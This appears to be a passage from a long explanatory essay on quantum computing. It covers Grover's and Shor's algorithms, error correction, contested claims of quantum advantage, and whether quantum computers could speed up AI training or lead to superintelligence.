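3. Find the factors that 49 − 1 and 49 + 1 share with 15. They are 3 and 5.

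For a 2,048-bit number, the usual length in RSA encryption, the period is far too long to find by listing remainders. Shor's algorithm gives weights to a huge range of powers at once, then applies gates that cancel nearly every result that doesn't reveal the period. Decades of failed attempts are good evidence that ordinary computers can't factor large numbers quickly, though nobody has proved it.

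Lov Grover's 1996 search method extends the lock example to N codes. The right code's weight starts at 1/√N, and each round of checking and reflecting adds about 2/√N. The weight approaches 1 after about 0.79 × √N rounds. For a million codes, that is 785 checks, compared with an average of 500,000 when trying codes one at a time.

Charles Bennett and three colleagues proved that no quantum method can do fundamentally better if the only way to learn about the codes is to check them. Their proof compares a run in which one code is right with a run in which none is.

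1. A check flips the sign of the right code's weight w and so moves the state by a distance of 2|w|.
2. If no code is right, the squared weights add up to at most 1 at every check, and to at most T over T checks. At least one of the N codes therefore gets a total of no more than T/N.
3. For that code, the sizes of the weights themselves add up to at most √(T × T/N), or T/√N.
4. If that code is the right one, the final state is therefore at most 2T/√N away from the state with no right code.
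5. A measurement can distinguish two states with certainty only if they are √2 apart, so T must be at least 0.71 × √N.

Grover's 0.79 is close to this minimum. A larger speedup has to exploit some structure in the problem, as Shor's does.

### What stays out of reach

Given enough time and memory, an ordinary computer can do anything a quantum computer can, by storing all 2^n weights of an n-qubit state and updating them gate by gate. Quantum computers therefore change how long a computation takes, but not what is computable.

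Theorists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows only as a power of its size. BPP is the class of problems tractable for ordinary computers that can make random choices, and BQP is the class tractable for quantum computers. NP contains problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as fitting a school timetable. The hardest of these are NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

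Most theorists believe that BQP is larger than BPP but doesn't include the NP-complete problems, though neither belief has been proved. For an NP-complete puzzle with 100 yes-or-no choices, Grover's method cuts the number of checks from about 10^30 to 10^15, but with 200 choices it needs about 10^30 again. Factoring is in NP but probably isn't NP-complete, so Shor's method doesn't carry over to NP-complete problems such as timetabling.

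### The break-even sum

Suppose an ordinary machine makes 10^12 checks per second and a quantum computer takes 10 milliseconds per check. Searching N items takes the first machine N × 10^-12 seconds and the second √N × 10^-2 seconds. The two times are equal when √N is 10^10, and both are then 10^8 seconds, or about three years. The ordinary machine wins every shorter race. (Using 0.79 × √N quantum checks and an average of N/2 ordinary ones lengthens the time by about a quarter.)

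In general, the break-even time is

(time per quantum check)² × number of ordinary machines ÷ (time per ordinary check).

Against a thousand ordinary machines, the three years become about 3,200 years. *The Fast for the Curious* (2025) explains that Grover's method speeds up only checks made in sequence, so k quantum computers are only √k times as fast as one, while k ordinary computers are k times as fast as one.

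The break-even time grows with the square of the time a quantum check takes, so it depends heavily on the assumed 10 milliseconds. If each check were a hundred times faster, a quantum computer would break even with one ordinary machine in under three hours, and with a thousand in about four months.

Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, estimated the time per check from the design of the kind of quantum computer Google builds. Most of that time goes to Toffoli gates, which are reversible gates that can do ordinary logic. Each takes about 170 microseconds with error correction, so a check with only 100 of them would take 17 milliseconds. One core of an ordinary processor needs 33 nanoseconds. The quantum computer would have to run for 2.4 hours to catch up with one core, and for about a year to catch up with 3,000.

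They also estimated the running time of a realistic example, simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a solution and gradually accepts fewer changes that make it worse. For a puzzle with 512 two-way choices, a quantum step takes 440 milliseconds and an ordinary step takes 7 nanoseconds. The table shows the break-even time for this example. The lower rows are hypothetical because the known speedup for annealing is only quadratic.

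| If the speedup were | One core | A thousandfold parallel | A millionfold parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic | 3 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

*Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) made more generous assumptions about the quantum computer, giving it 10,000 logical (error-corrected) qubits, all working at once, with gates that take 10 microseconds each. But it compared that computer with a more demanding classical alternative, a special-purpose chip the size of NVIDIA's A100 instead of a processor core. The chip does 550 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the quantum computer does 10,500.

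They then calculated how much work each check could contain if the quantum computer had to be faster than the chip within 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days. A quadratic speedup allows a fifth of one 16-bit operation, or 68 operations on single bits, and hardly any useful check is that simple. A cubic speedup allows 45,800 16-bit operations and a quartic one 2.8 million. They also found that a quantum computer would take in data about 10,000 times more slowly than the chip, so it suits long calculations on small inputs.

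Both groups conclude that quadratic speedups won't give a practical advantage on foreseeable machines. This is more credible because their employers, Google and Microsoft, were developing quantum computers, and because most of the assumptions favour the quantum side. The conclusion is weaker for problems that ordinary computers can't split into parts and run in parallel. If the chip could do only one operation per clock tick, Hoefler and colleagues' quantum computer could use several thousand operations per check and still be faster, though they call that case extremely unrealistic. Faster error correction would also help. Toffoli gates a hundred times as fast would cut the 880 years in the table to 32 days.

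Later results are mostly consistent with this. *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks* (2026) compares a quantum walk, a search that moves through a network of possibilities, with an ordinary version running on a custom-programmed chip. Even if each physical operation takes only 20 nanoseconds, the quantum walk overtakes the ordinary version only after about 1,000 years.

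Bitcoin mining shows how a deadline can make quantum search impractical. Miners look for an input whose scrambled output falls below a target, and in January 2025 this took about 2^79 tries. Grover's method would need 5 × 10^11 to 10^12 checks. At one second per check, one quantum computer would take roughly 20,000 years, but Bitcoin allows ten minutes. Finishing a billion times sooner would take a billion squared, or 10^18, quantum computers. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (Dallaire-Demers, 2026), a company-funded study, uses a detailed hardware model and estimates about 10^23 qubits drawing 10^25 watts, a fortieth of the Sun's output. The present network of ordinary machines draws 15 gigawatts.

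### Error correction

A physical qubit goes wrong about once in a thousand operations, and useful algorithms need millions or billions of operations. A quantum computer can't correct these errors by keeping three copies of each qubit and taking a majority vote, as an ordinary computer could with bits, because an unknown quantum state can't be copied and measuring a qubit destroys its weights.

Error-correcting codes instead spread one logical qubit over many physical qubits. The machine uses extra qubits to check groups of these physical qubits, for example by testing whether an even number of qubits in a group are 1. The checks reveal where an error happened without revealing the logical qubit's state. A program called a decoder then uses the results to work out the most likely errors. The machine repeats this cycle throughout the computation.

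More physical qubits also mean more things that can fail, so the method works only if each fails rarely enough. If p is the physical error rate, p* the threshold and d the code's distance (a measure of its redundancy), then

logical error rate ∝ (p/p*)^((d+1)/2).

Below the threshold, every increase of d by two divides the logical error rate by p*/p. Above it, a larger code makes matters worse.

*Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) describes the best demonstration so far, which stored logical qubits in Quantinuum's Helios, a machine with 98 barium-ion qubits.

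| Distance | Qubits holding data | Qubits in total | Errors per million cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 13 | 550 |
| 5 | 19 | 37 | 38 |
| 7 | 37 | 73 | 5 |

On average, each step cut the errors by a factor of 12. The last figure is based on only three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 cycles each, so the true rate could easily be from 3 to 9 errors per million cycles. In a comparable test, Google's Willow chip made 772 errors per million cycles, according to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*.

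However, Helios is much slower than superconducting chips like Google's, for which Babbush and colleagues assumed cycles of one microsecond. Lavasani and colleagues' fastest decoders need a few tenths of a millisecond per cycle, about a tenth of the time the machine takes, which implies that its cycles last several milliseconds. The break-even time for Grover's method is proportional to the square of the time per check, so cycles a thousand times as long make the break-even time a million times as long.

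Storing a qubit is also easier than computing with it. At distance 5, operations on two logical qubits failed 7 times in 100,000, compared with 95 times without error correction. Distance 7 would have needed more qubits than Helios has. These tests used only Clifford gates, such as the Hadamard gate, which ordinary computers can simulate efficiently. A quantum speedup needs at least one other kind of gate, usually the T gate, which is harder to protect. The decoder also has to keep up with the machine, but in this experiment it ran afterwards. Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech called the work impressive but said it remained to be seen whether error rates would stay as low in more complex operations (The Vanguard USA, *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity*, 2026).

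Other groups have reached different milestones. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) notes that Google's main result was also storage, with errors decoded afterward, that an earlier Quantinuum machine corrected errors during a computation but used small codes, and that QuEra's experiment with 48 logical qubits detected errors without correcting them, so the team had to discard faulty runs. According to *Logical gate set tomography* (2026), leading research has moved from storing logical qubits to operating on them.

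*Demonstration of measurement-free universal fault-tolerant quantum computation* (2025) reports using Grover's method on three logical qubits to search eight items, two of which were correct. The quantum computer succeeded slightly less often than the best non-quantum strategy limited to one check, which succeeds 46% of the time.

### Claims of quantum advantage

Quantum advantage means that a quantum computer does something no ordinary computer could do in a reasonable time. The usual test is random circuit sampling, in which the quantum computer applies random gates and records the measured bits. The task has little practical use, but it is hard to simulate on an ordinary computer.

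In 2019 a Google chip with 53 qubits took 200 seconds to do a sampling task that the company said would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. Other researchers soon estimated that a supercomputer could do it in two and a half days, and eventually produced better samples on ordinary chips in less time than the experiment had taken.

The same thing happened in 2026, within months. In July, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced a computation with 70 logical qubits and 468 T gates that took about 15 minutes. Jay Gambetta, the head of IBM Research, said the field was "firmly in the quantum advantage era". The main advance was a way to certify the quality of the samples without simulating the whole computation. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026), the paper behind the claim, describes a version with 64 logical qubits and 314 T gates.

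In November, Qiu, Qing and colleagues reproduced that 64-qubit version on eight NVIDIA chips (*Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, 2026). They took 864 seconds, compared with IBM's 870. Their certified fidelity, where 1 is perfect, was at least 0.908, and IBM's was at least 0.349. They also reproduced a related 70-qubit experiment in 1,265 seconds. IBM's team had estimated that this would take up to 10^25 seconds. Other researchers had already computed the exact probabilities of the samples from July's 468-gate circuit.

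The certificate made the 64-qubit circuit easier to imitate. The experimenters could place T gates only where they wouldn't disturb the error checks, and most of those places were near the end of the circuit. Only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of the 73 layers, and late T gates add little work for an ordinary computer. Larger experiments could still outperform ordinary computers. Qiu and colleagues' method needs 256 gigabytes of memory per sample for the 70-qubit experiment, but would need a thousand times more at 90 qubits.

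In September, Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made another claim in *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers*. They ran random circuits on 61 qubits of a machine that customers can pay to use over the internet. They estimate that computing the weight of one possible result takes about 10^22 complex-number operations. Each of these takes eight ordinary operations, so LineShine would need ten hours. Like Google's 10,000 years, this estimate assumes known methods.

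### The distance to useful machines

Factoring is the best-studied useful task. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) cites a design that breaks 2,048-bit RSA with 6,190 logical qubits and 2.7 billion Toffoli gates. The number of physical qubits needed depends on the error-correcting code and how long the attacker can wait. The references in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) show estimates falling from 20 million physical qubits to fewer than a million, then to 100,000 and 10,000.

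| Design | Physical qubits | Time | Millions of qubit-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 6.7 |
| Superconducting, 2025 | 1 million | 1 week | 7 |
| Neutral atoms, 2026 | 102,000 | 97 days | 9.9 |
| Cat qubits, 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.07 |

Multiplying qubits by days shows that much of the saving in qubits in the first three rows came from longer running times. The atomic design does use better codes, since it assumes cycles a thousand times as long as the superconducting ones. It comes from *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026), by Cain, Xu and colleagues, most of whom work at a company that develops such machines. The paper's smallest RSA designs, with 11,000 to 14,000 atoms, would take years. Experimenters have trapped 6,100 atoms but computed with only about 500, and their cycles took several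 milliseconds, while the design assumes one millisecond. The design in the last row, from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), relies on a type of superconducting qubit that suppresses one of the two kinds of error by itself.

Quantinuum plans to build a fully error-corrected machine, Apollo, by 2029. It projects that 30,000 physical qubits would give 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a trillion, or 300 physical qubits for each logical one. If each step up in code distance cuts the error rate twelvefold, reaching that rate takes a distance of 19 to 21, which requires 271 to 331 data qubits per logical qubit. The projection therefore seems to leave out the qubits that check for errors, which nearly doubled the total on Helios.

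IBM's current chip, Nighthawk r2, runs about 7,500 operations on 120 qubits and returns up to 100,000 samples per second. Its successor should run 10,000 operations on 520 qubits, and IBM plans to link two of them in 2027. IT-Online's *IBM’s Quantum Nighthawk adds speed and quality* (2026) reports that the successor has 2,034 physical qubits. The US Department of Energy aims for 100 logical qubits and 100,000 hard operations (such as T gates) by late 2028, about 230 times as many hard operations as IBM has shown so far.

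IBM plans a machine called Starling for 2029, with 200 logical qubits and 100 million operations, according to Xataka's *IBM prepara Kookaburra, el procesador cuántico*. RTTNews' *IBM To Invest More Than $10 Bln In Quantum Computing* (2026) describes a later machine, Blue Jay, with 2,000 qubits and a billion operations. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) forecasts the first practical uses, including some simulations of quantum systems, at a million to a billion operations, and broad use in chemistry, materials science and code-breaking at a billion to a trillion.

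Neither IBM machine could run Grover's method for enough steps to beat an ordinary computer. If each check takes 100 operations, Starling could make a million checks in one run, enough to search 10^12 items. The ordinary machine in the break-even calculation searches that many in one second. Blue Jay could search 10^14 items, which would take the ordinary machine 100 seconds. Breaking even would take 10^10 checks, or a trillion operations without a fatal error.

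## Would quantum computers speed up the training or running of AI?

Today's AI systems use nearly all their operations to multiply matrices, which are large tables of stored numbers. Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, takes about 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token to run and took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations to train.

A quantum computer could speed this up only if it loaded the stored numbers, did the algebra in far fewer steps and returned an answer that an AI system could use. Researchers have found ways to do some algebra in fewer steps, but loading the numbers and reading out the answer have been much harder.

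### Solving linear equations

Most of this work began with the HHL algorithm, which Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published in 2009. It solves systems of linear equations, written Ax = b, where A is a matrix of known coefficients, b is a list of known numbers and x is the list of unknowns. Several older learning methods, such as linear regression, work by solving such a system.

A system of two equations, 3x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ + 3x₂ = 0, shows the idea.

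1. The matrix A stretches the list (1, 1) by a factor of 4 and the list (1, −1) by a factor of 2, without turning either. These factors are its eigenvalues.
2. The right-hand side, (1, 0), is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1).
3. Dividing each part by its own factor undoes the stretching and leaves an eighth of (1, 1) plus a quarter of (1, −1).
4. The sum is (3/8, −1/8), which solves both equations.

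HHL does the same with quantum weights. The entries of b become the weights of a set of qubits, so a trillion entries fit into 40 qubits. The algorithm writes the eigenvalue of each part into extra qubits, shrinks each part according to its eigenvalue, and then runs the writing stage backwards to clear the extra qubits. For N equations, the number of steps grows only as a power of log N, whereas an ordinary computer needs at least N steps just to read the equations.

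This speedup has several conditions:

- The machine must be able to prepare b as a quantum state quickly.
- It must also be able to look up the entries of A quickly, and in the original algorithm most of those entries must be zero. The weight matrices of a language model are mostly non-zero.
- The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, called the condition number, must be small, because the number of steps grows as a power of it. It is 2 in the example above.
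- The user must want only a summary of x. Measuring the answer in the example gives "first unknown" 90% of the time and "second unknown" 10% of the time, and never shows the minus sign. Forty qubits yield at most 40 bits per run, so reading out a trillion unknowns would take tens of billions of runs.

In *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning*, Tomašev, McClean and Bausch (2026) note that matrices in machine learning often have large condition numbers. They conclude that nobody yet knows of a specific problem for which quantum linear algebra gives an exponential speedup from start to finish. All three work at Google, which builds quantum computers, so they have no obvious reason to understate the prospects.

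Huang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Vast World of Quantum Advantage*, point out that the HHL algorithm is much faster than any ordinary method if quantum computers have a large advantage on at least one problem, as most theorists believe they do. But many of its proposed practical uses turned out to offer only modest speedups.

### Getting the data in

HHL and its many offshoots assume a quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would let a quantum computer look up many stored numbers at once, in superposition. According to Huang and colleagues, the best known error-corrected design needs an amount of hardware and time proportional to the number of entries. A trillion entries may fit into 40 qubits, but loading them takes about as much work as reading them one by one. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*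 that the ordinary processors that keep a QRAM running could often solve the problem themselves.

Loading numbers without a QRAM is also slow. Hoefler and colleagues' hypothetical quantum computer, with its ten-microsecond gates, could load at most a billion bits a second. A language model uses all its weights for each token it generates. At 8 bits per weight, Chinchilla's would take over nine minutes to load, while an H100 reads them from its memory in 21 milliseconds.

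Maria Spiropulu, a physicist at Caltech, and Hartmut Neven, who heads Google's quantum computing laboratory, reply in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (2026) that a company could load its data once and then train many models on it. They cite a 2021 algorithm that Neven co-authored for training certain very wide and deep neural networks. With n training examples, about as many weights, and t passes through the data, ordinary training takes about t × n² steps. The quantum method would take n steps to load the data and t × log n to train.

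If it worked for a model like Chinchilla, loading 1.4 trillion tokens at ten microseconds each would take 162 days, and further training runs would take almost no time. That is much faster than a single H100, which would need about 19 years for the same training at its peak 16-bit speed, but Colossus would need only 50 minutes.

But Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge that nobody knows how to build the required QRAM with error correction at an acceptable cost. The algorithm is designed for networks so wide that training them amounts to solving linear equations. Its output is a quantum state that gives predictions when measured. Copying 70 billion trained weights out of that state to run the model on ordinary chips would take billions of measurements.

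### Ordinary algorithms that caught up

One of the most promising quantum speedups was for recommendation systems, which use a huge table of past purchases or ratings to predict which products a customer will like. A quantum algorithm seemed exponentially faster at this than any ordinary one. In 2018 the computer scientist Ewin Tang found an ordinary algorithm with comparable performance, and other researchers then did the same for several related problems. Replacing a quantum method in this way is called dequantisation.

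Huang and colleagues illustrate the trick with a simpler task, measuring how similar two very long lists of numbers are. Multiply the lists entry by entry and add up the products. For lists x and y whose squares each add up to 1, the total lies between −1 and 1. A quantum computer that held both lists as states could estimate it in very few steps. An ordinary computer can do so too:

1. Pick a position i at random, with probability x_i².
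2. Record the ratio y_i/x_i.
3. Repeat, and average the ratios.

The average is correct because each position contributes x_i² × y_i/x_i, which equals x_i × y_i. With x = (0.6, 0.8) and y = (0.8, 0.6), for example, the ratio is 1.33 in 36% of cases and 0.75 in 64%, which averages 0.96, the correct total. For lists of any length, the ratios have a variance of at most 1, so 10,000 samples give an error of about 0.01.

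The comparison between quantum and ordinary computers was unfair because it assumed that the data had already been arranged conveniently for the quantum computer. Much of the gap in speed disappears when the ordinary computer gets similar help, in this case a way to pick positions in the data with the right probabilities.

Dequantisation has limits. Tang's method needs a few broad patterns to explain most of the table, as a few kinds of taste explain most film ratings. It doesn't work on the large sparse systems where the case for HHL is strongest. Zhao and colleagues say that quantum computers keep a smaller, polynomial speedup even for recommendations. Tomašev and colleagues report that one method for finding the main patterns keeps a proven exponential advantage if the data arrive as quantum states rather than stored numbers. But companies train AI on text, images and code, which are stored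 as ordinary numbers.

### Training a quantum circuit

Much quantum machine learning uses a variational circuit instead of the HHL algorithm. The circuit's gates have adjustable angles, which play the same role as the weights in a neural network. The quantum computer runs the circuit many times, measuring the output each time. An ordinary computer uses the measurements to estimate how the error would change with each angle (the gradient), then adjusts the angles to reduce the error.

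In 2018 Jarrod McClean and colleagues at Google showed that the gradients in large random circuits shrink exponentially as qubits are added, leaving a flat landscape called a barren plateau. Such a circuit spreads the state of its n qubits over all 2^n weights, so changing one angle hardly affects anything a measurement can detect.

Measurement noise makes small gradients hard to detect. The average of M measurements has an error of about 1/√M, so detecting a gradient half as large takes four times as many measurements. Suppose the typical gradient halves with every two extra qubits. At 50 qubits it would be about 2^-25, and detecting it would take roughly 2^50, or 10^15, measurements. At 100,000 samples per second, IBM's Nighthawk chip would need about 360 years to take enough measurements to show which way to adjust one angle.

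Designers can avoid barren plateaus by restricting the circuit, but this may remove the reason for using a quantum computer. *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* (2023) argues that the known remedies confine the state to a small part of the 2^n possibilities. The size of that part grows only as a power of n, so an ordinary computer can often simulate the circuit. Quantum convolutional networks, modelled on the networks that classify images, are an example. Their gradients shrink slowly, and Tomašev and colleagues report that an ordinary computer can effectively simulate them if it has some measurements of the data.

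The argument covers only known remedies and leaves room for polynomial speedups. In 2025 researchers at Google and elsewhere found a family of generative models (which produce new samples resembling their training data) that a quantum computer can train efficiently but that ordinary computers probably can't sample from. This shows that the two properties can go together. No one knows whether any natural data resemble what these models produce.

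Tomašev and colleagues reply more generally that a quantum computer can run any ordinary neural network by using reversible gates. A designer could start from a trained network, insert quantum gates that at first do nothing, and train further. The result would be at least as accurate as the original.

By Hoefler and colleagues' figures, however, a quantum computer would take about 1,700 years to do what an ordinary chip does in one second, so the added gates would have to save an enormous number of steps.

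### Proven advantages, and over which rivals

Mathematicians have proved that quantum computers can learn some things better than ordinary computers can. Each proof applies to a particular kind of data and a particular kind of competing machine.

*When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) describes a classification task based on the discrete logarithm. Dividing the first six powers of 3 by 7 leaves the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. The remainders from the first three powers are labelled "yes" and the rest "no". The labels look random if one sees only the remainders, but they follow a simple rule in the exponents. For numbers hundreds of digits long, a version of Shor's algorithm can recover the exponents, and no efficient ordinary method is known. A quantum classifier can therefore learn the rule. If discrete logarithms are hard for ordinary computers, as the proof assumes, an ordinary learner does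 little better than guessing, however many examples it sees. Nobody has found a natural data set with this structure.

*Quantum machine learning* (2025), a set of lecture notes, explains how an ordinary computer can sometimes learn from examples what a quantum circuit does, even when the circuit is too hard to simulate. Suppose a circuit takes in 100 numbers as weights and outputs the average of a measurement. Whatever its gates do, this average is a sum of products of two inputs, with each product multiplied by a fixed coefficient. There are only 5,050 coefficients, so an ordinary program can work them out from about that many exact examples. This works even if the circuit uses so many extra qubits that simulating it is impossible.

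The broadest recent claim concerns memory rather than speed. Zhao and colleagues prove that a small quantum computer can classify items, find the main patterns in a data set and solve linear systems while reading the data as a stream. Any ordinary computer would need exponentially more memory to do as well on the same number of samples. The proof doesn't depend on a conjecture about which problems are hard.

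Their method, quantum oracle sketching, builds up a QRAM-style lookup without storing the data. If there are a million possible items, each with a yes-or-no property, and the computer sees 100 million random examples, each item turns up about 100 times. Whenever a "yes" item appears, the computer turns that item's weight by 1.8 degrees and discards the example. By the end, the weight of every "yes" item has turned by about 180 degrees, which flips its sign, as the check did in the lock example. An algorithm that uses ten such lookups needs a hundred times as many examples as one that uses a single lookup, because each lookup must also have a smaller error.

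Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on film reviews, which they sorted into positive and negative, and on gene activity in blood cells. No quantum computer could yet run the method, so they estimated the results on ordinary computers. In these estimates, the method used fewer than 60 logical qubits to match ordinary programs that stored ten thousand to a million times as many numbers.

The saving makes little practical difference at this size. A million times 60 is 60 million numbers, which take up 240 megabytes at 32 bits each, less memory than an ordinary phone has. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer with enough memory would take a comparable number of steps and might finish sooner, because its gates are faster.

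For very large data sets, running time becomes the problem. A rotation that depends on 40 qubits takes roughly 40 Toffoli gates, or about 7 milliseconds by Babbush and colleagues' figures. At that rate, processing a stream as long as Chinchilla's training text would take about 300 years. Many of the rotations could in principle run in parallel, which might greatly shorten this time.

Quantum Frontiers' post about the result, *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, says that 300 logical qubits could outperform an ordinary machine built from every atom in the observable universe, but that seeing this advantage would take data and processing time on the same scale. It also says that the result doesn't yet imply any immediate use for large language models. The method suits experiments that produce more data than anyone can store. The Large Hadron Collider, for example, keeps only perhaps one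 in 100,000 of its events.

Quantum computers have their clearest advantage when the data are themselves quantum. Spiropulu and Neven describe a 2022 experiment in which a quantum computer processed quantum states before measuring them. It learned some of their properties from exponentially fewer examples than a learner that measures each state separately, and no amount of ordinary computing can make up the difference. Using this method outside the laboratory would require sensors that pass on quantum states intact.

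Spiropulu and Neven also list the main quantum methods for machine learning, and every one comes with a caveat.

| Task | Quantum method | Hoped-for gain | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | HHL | exponential | data input and output, type of matrix |
| Finding the main patterns | quantum principal component analysis | exponential | data input and output |
| Classification | quantum kernels | access to new kinds of pattern | no demonstrated advantage on real data |
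| Generating images and other data | quantum generative models | better samples | no practical advantage yet |
| Searching data | Grover's method | quadratic | pays only in very long runs |
| Training | several optimisation methods | faster training | large speedups only for very specific problems |

### What a partial speedup is worth

A quantum computer might still speed up some small part of AI training. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on the whole. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same,

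overall speedup = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p/s].

If 5% of the work became instantaneous, the whole would run 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times as fast. Training compute for leading models has grown about fourfold a year, so this gain equals roughly two weeks of that growth. Doubling the overall speed would require removing half the work, and a tenfold speedup would require removing 90%. In a language model, only the matrix multiplications make up that large a share, and no known quantum method speeds them up once the time to load the data and read out the result is included.

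Amdahl's law assumes that the task stays the same, but a quantum computer could matter more by producing something that ordinary computers can't.

### Indirect benefits

Quantum computers are most likely to help AI in chemistry. The most accurate standard methods for calculating how electrons behave in a molecule take at least 64 times as long when the molecule doubles in size. Density functional theory is faster, taking 8 to 16 times as long for the same doubling, but it relies on an approximation. AI models trained on such calculations can predict the properties of new molecules very quickly, but they reproduce the errors in their training data. Those errors are worst where electrons strongly influence one another, which is where quantum computers should do best.

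Tomašev and colleagues suspect that quantum computers' first real contribution to AI will be supplying such training data. The data would be scarce, so researchers would have to choose examples carefully. A machine that took an hour per molecule would produce fewer than 9,000 a year. Another possible source is the magnetic behaviour of atomic nuclei. Google and researchers at Berkeley have used a quantum computer to work out distances within small molecules from this behaviour, and Spiropulu and Neven hope to extend the method to proteins.

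These data would make AI better at chemistry and materials science. They would not obviously help it write, plan or do mathematics.

Quantum simulations could also help researchers find better materials for chips. Wires take about half of a chip's energy, and Ho and colleagues thought that their capacitance might fall as much as tenfold. If simulations led to an insulating material that achieved this, the whole chip would, by Amdahl's law, do 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8 times as much computing per watt. At the recent rate of improvement, that is about two years of progress. The discovery would be valuable, but manufacturers would first have to learn to make the material at scale, and researchers might find it earlier with ordinary computers or laboratory work.

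An AI system could also call a quantum computer as a tool, as it now calls a calculator or a search engine. It would send off a problem and wait for the result, while its own reasoning still ran on ordinary chips. Spiropulu and Neven argue that an AI with access to better solutions to hard optimisation problems would be more valuable than one without, though the same is true of human engineers.

The need for quantum simulations may also shrink as ordinary AI improves. Neural networks can approximate the state of many interacting particles without storing all 2^n weights. These networks are still very hard to train for large systems of strongly interacting particles, so they haven't made quantum computers unnecessary, but they have improved the non-quantum results a quantum computer must beat.

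### AI that helps build quantum computers

At present AI helps quantum computing much more than quantum computing helps AI. The clearest case is the decoder used in error correction. Google's AlphaQubit, published in 2024, is the same type of neural network as a language model. Its developers trained it first on simulated circuits with errors they had inserted, so they knew the right answers, and then on data from real hardware. According to Spiropulu and Neven, it made fewer errors than the best decoders designed by people. Tomašev and colleagues report that its successor can also handle colour codes, the type Quantinuum tested on Helios, and can process each cycle in under a microsecond on average.

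Better decoders can also widen the choice of error-correcting codes. Engineers have tended to choose codes that already had a fast decoder, even if other codes would need fewer physical qubits. Researchers now also use AI to search for new codes. Tomašev and colleagues list Cain and colleagues' 10,000-atom design for Shor's algorithm among the studies that used AI agents for this search. Other AI programs tune the pulses that control qubits, and Google is training models to predict a quantum chip's performance from its design.

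Tomašev and colleagues expect a cycle in which AI improves quantum computers and quantum computers supply better data for AI. AI already helps improve quantum computers, but supplying better data will require machines with enough reliable logical qubits to simulate molecules that ordinary computers can't. For some years, then, AI will probably speed up the development of useful quantum computers more than quantum computers speed up the development of AI.

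### The debate over superintelligence

Spiropulu and Neven predict that by the time AI is a hundred years old, in the 2050s, it will have become "Quantum AI". They reason that the laws of physics determine what any information-processing system can do, so the most advanced AI will eventually use the most powerful operations that physics allows. This makes it likely that advanced AI will have access to quantum computers, but not that it will do most of its computing on them. Tomašev and colleagues expect many tasks to run about as well on ordinary chips, so cost will keep most computing there.

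Another commercial argument for quantum AI is that training is becoming more expensive and using more energy. Spiropulu and Neven estimate that training a large language model takes about 10 gigawatt-hours and suggest that storing training data in superposition may one day reduce this. Electricity costs far less than the chips, so saving it is a weak reason to switch. A quantum computer would also have to reduce spending on chips, which would require speedups that loading data and reading out results have so far cancelled.

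Much of the optimistic case comes from people with a financial stake in quantum computing. Neven works for Google, Spiropulu co-founded a quantum networking company, and several of Zhao's co-authors work for Google or Oratomic, which develops quantum computers. But Google's researchers have published many of the strongest objections, including barren plateaus and the long break-even times of quadratic speedups.

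Scott Aaronson has long criticised exaggerated claims about quantum computing. In *Read the fine print* (2015), he warned that HHL-style speedups often vanish once the time needed for input and output is counted. He is just as critical of exaggerated claims about ordinary computers. On his blog, he dismissed a preprint claiming that an ordinary computer could do Grover's search with a number of checks proportional to the length of the code. That would mean finding one 20-bit code among a million in about 20 checks, and it is easy to prove that an ordinary computer needs more.

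A more sweeping argument holds that quantum computers can't lead to superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field. It runs roughly as follows:

1. To produce superintelligence through sheer computing power, a machine would have to get past the known limits of computation. It would need hypercomputation, the ability to solve problems that no ordinary computer could solve even with unlimited time, and fast solutions to the hardest problems in NP.
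2. Quantum computers can't do hypercomputation, and they probably can't solve NP-complete problems quickly.
3. So quantum computers don't open a path to superintelligence.

Line 2 is sound, since ordinary computers can simulate quantum ones and NP-complete problems are probably hard for both.

Line 1 is the weak point. The best-known problem that no computer can solve is deciding, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. No person can do this either, yet people do science, write books and design computers. An intellect could be far better than people at all of these without solving any problem of that kind. The same goes for NP-complete problems. Schools, for example, produce workable timetables every year without a method that quickly finds the best one in every case.

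The argument would also imply that faster ordinary chips can't contribute to superintelligence, since they can't do hypercomputation either. But larger training runs have made AI models much more capable without changing what is computable. To defend line 1, someone would have to show that human thought goes beyond computation, as Penrose claims.

Quantum computers give large speedups only on problems with the right structure, and nobody has shown that learning from ordinary data or reasoning about the everyday world has that structure. For the hardware argument, then, no known quantum algorithm lowers R, the number of operations per second that a human-level mind would need. A future algorithm might, but forecasters have no basis for predicting when.

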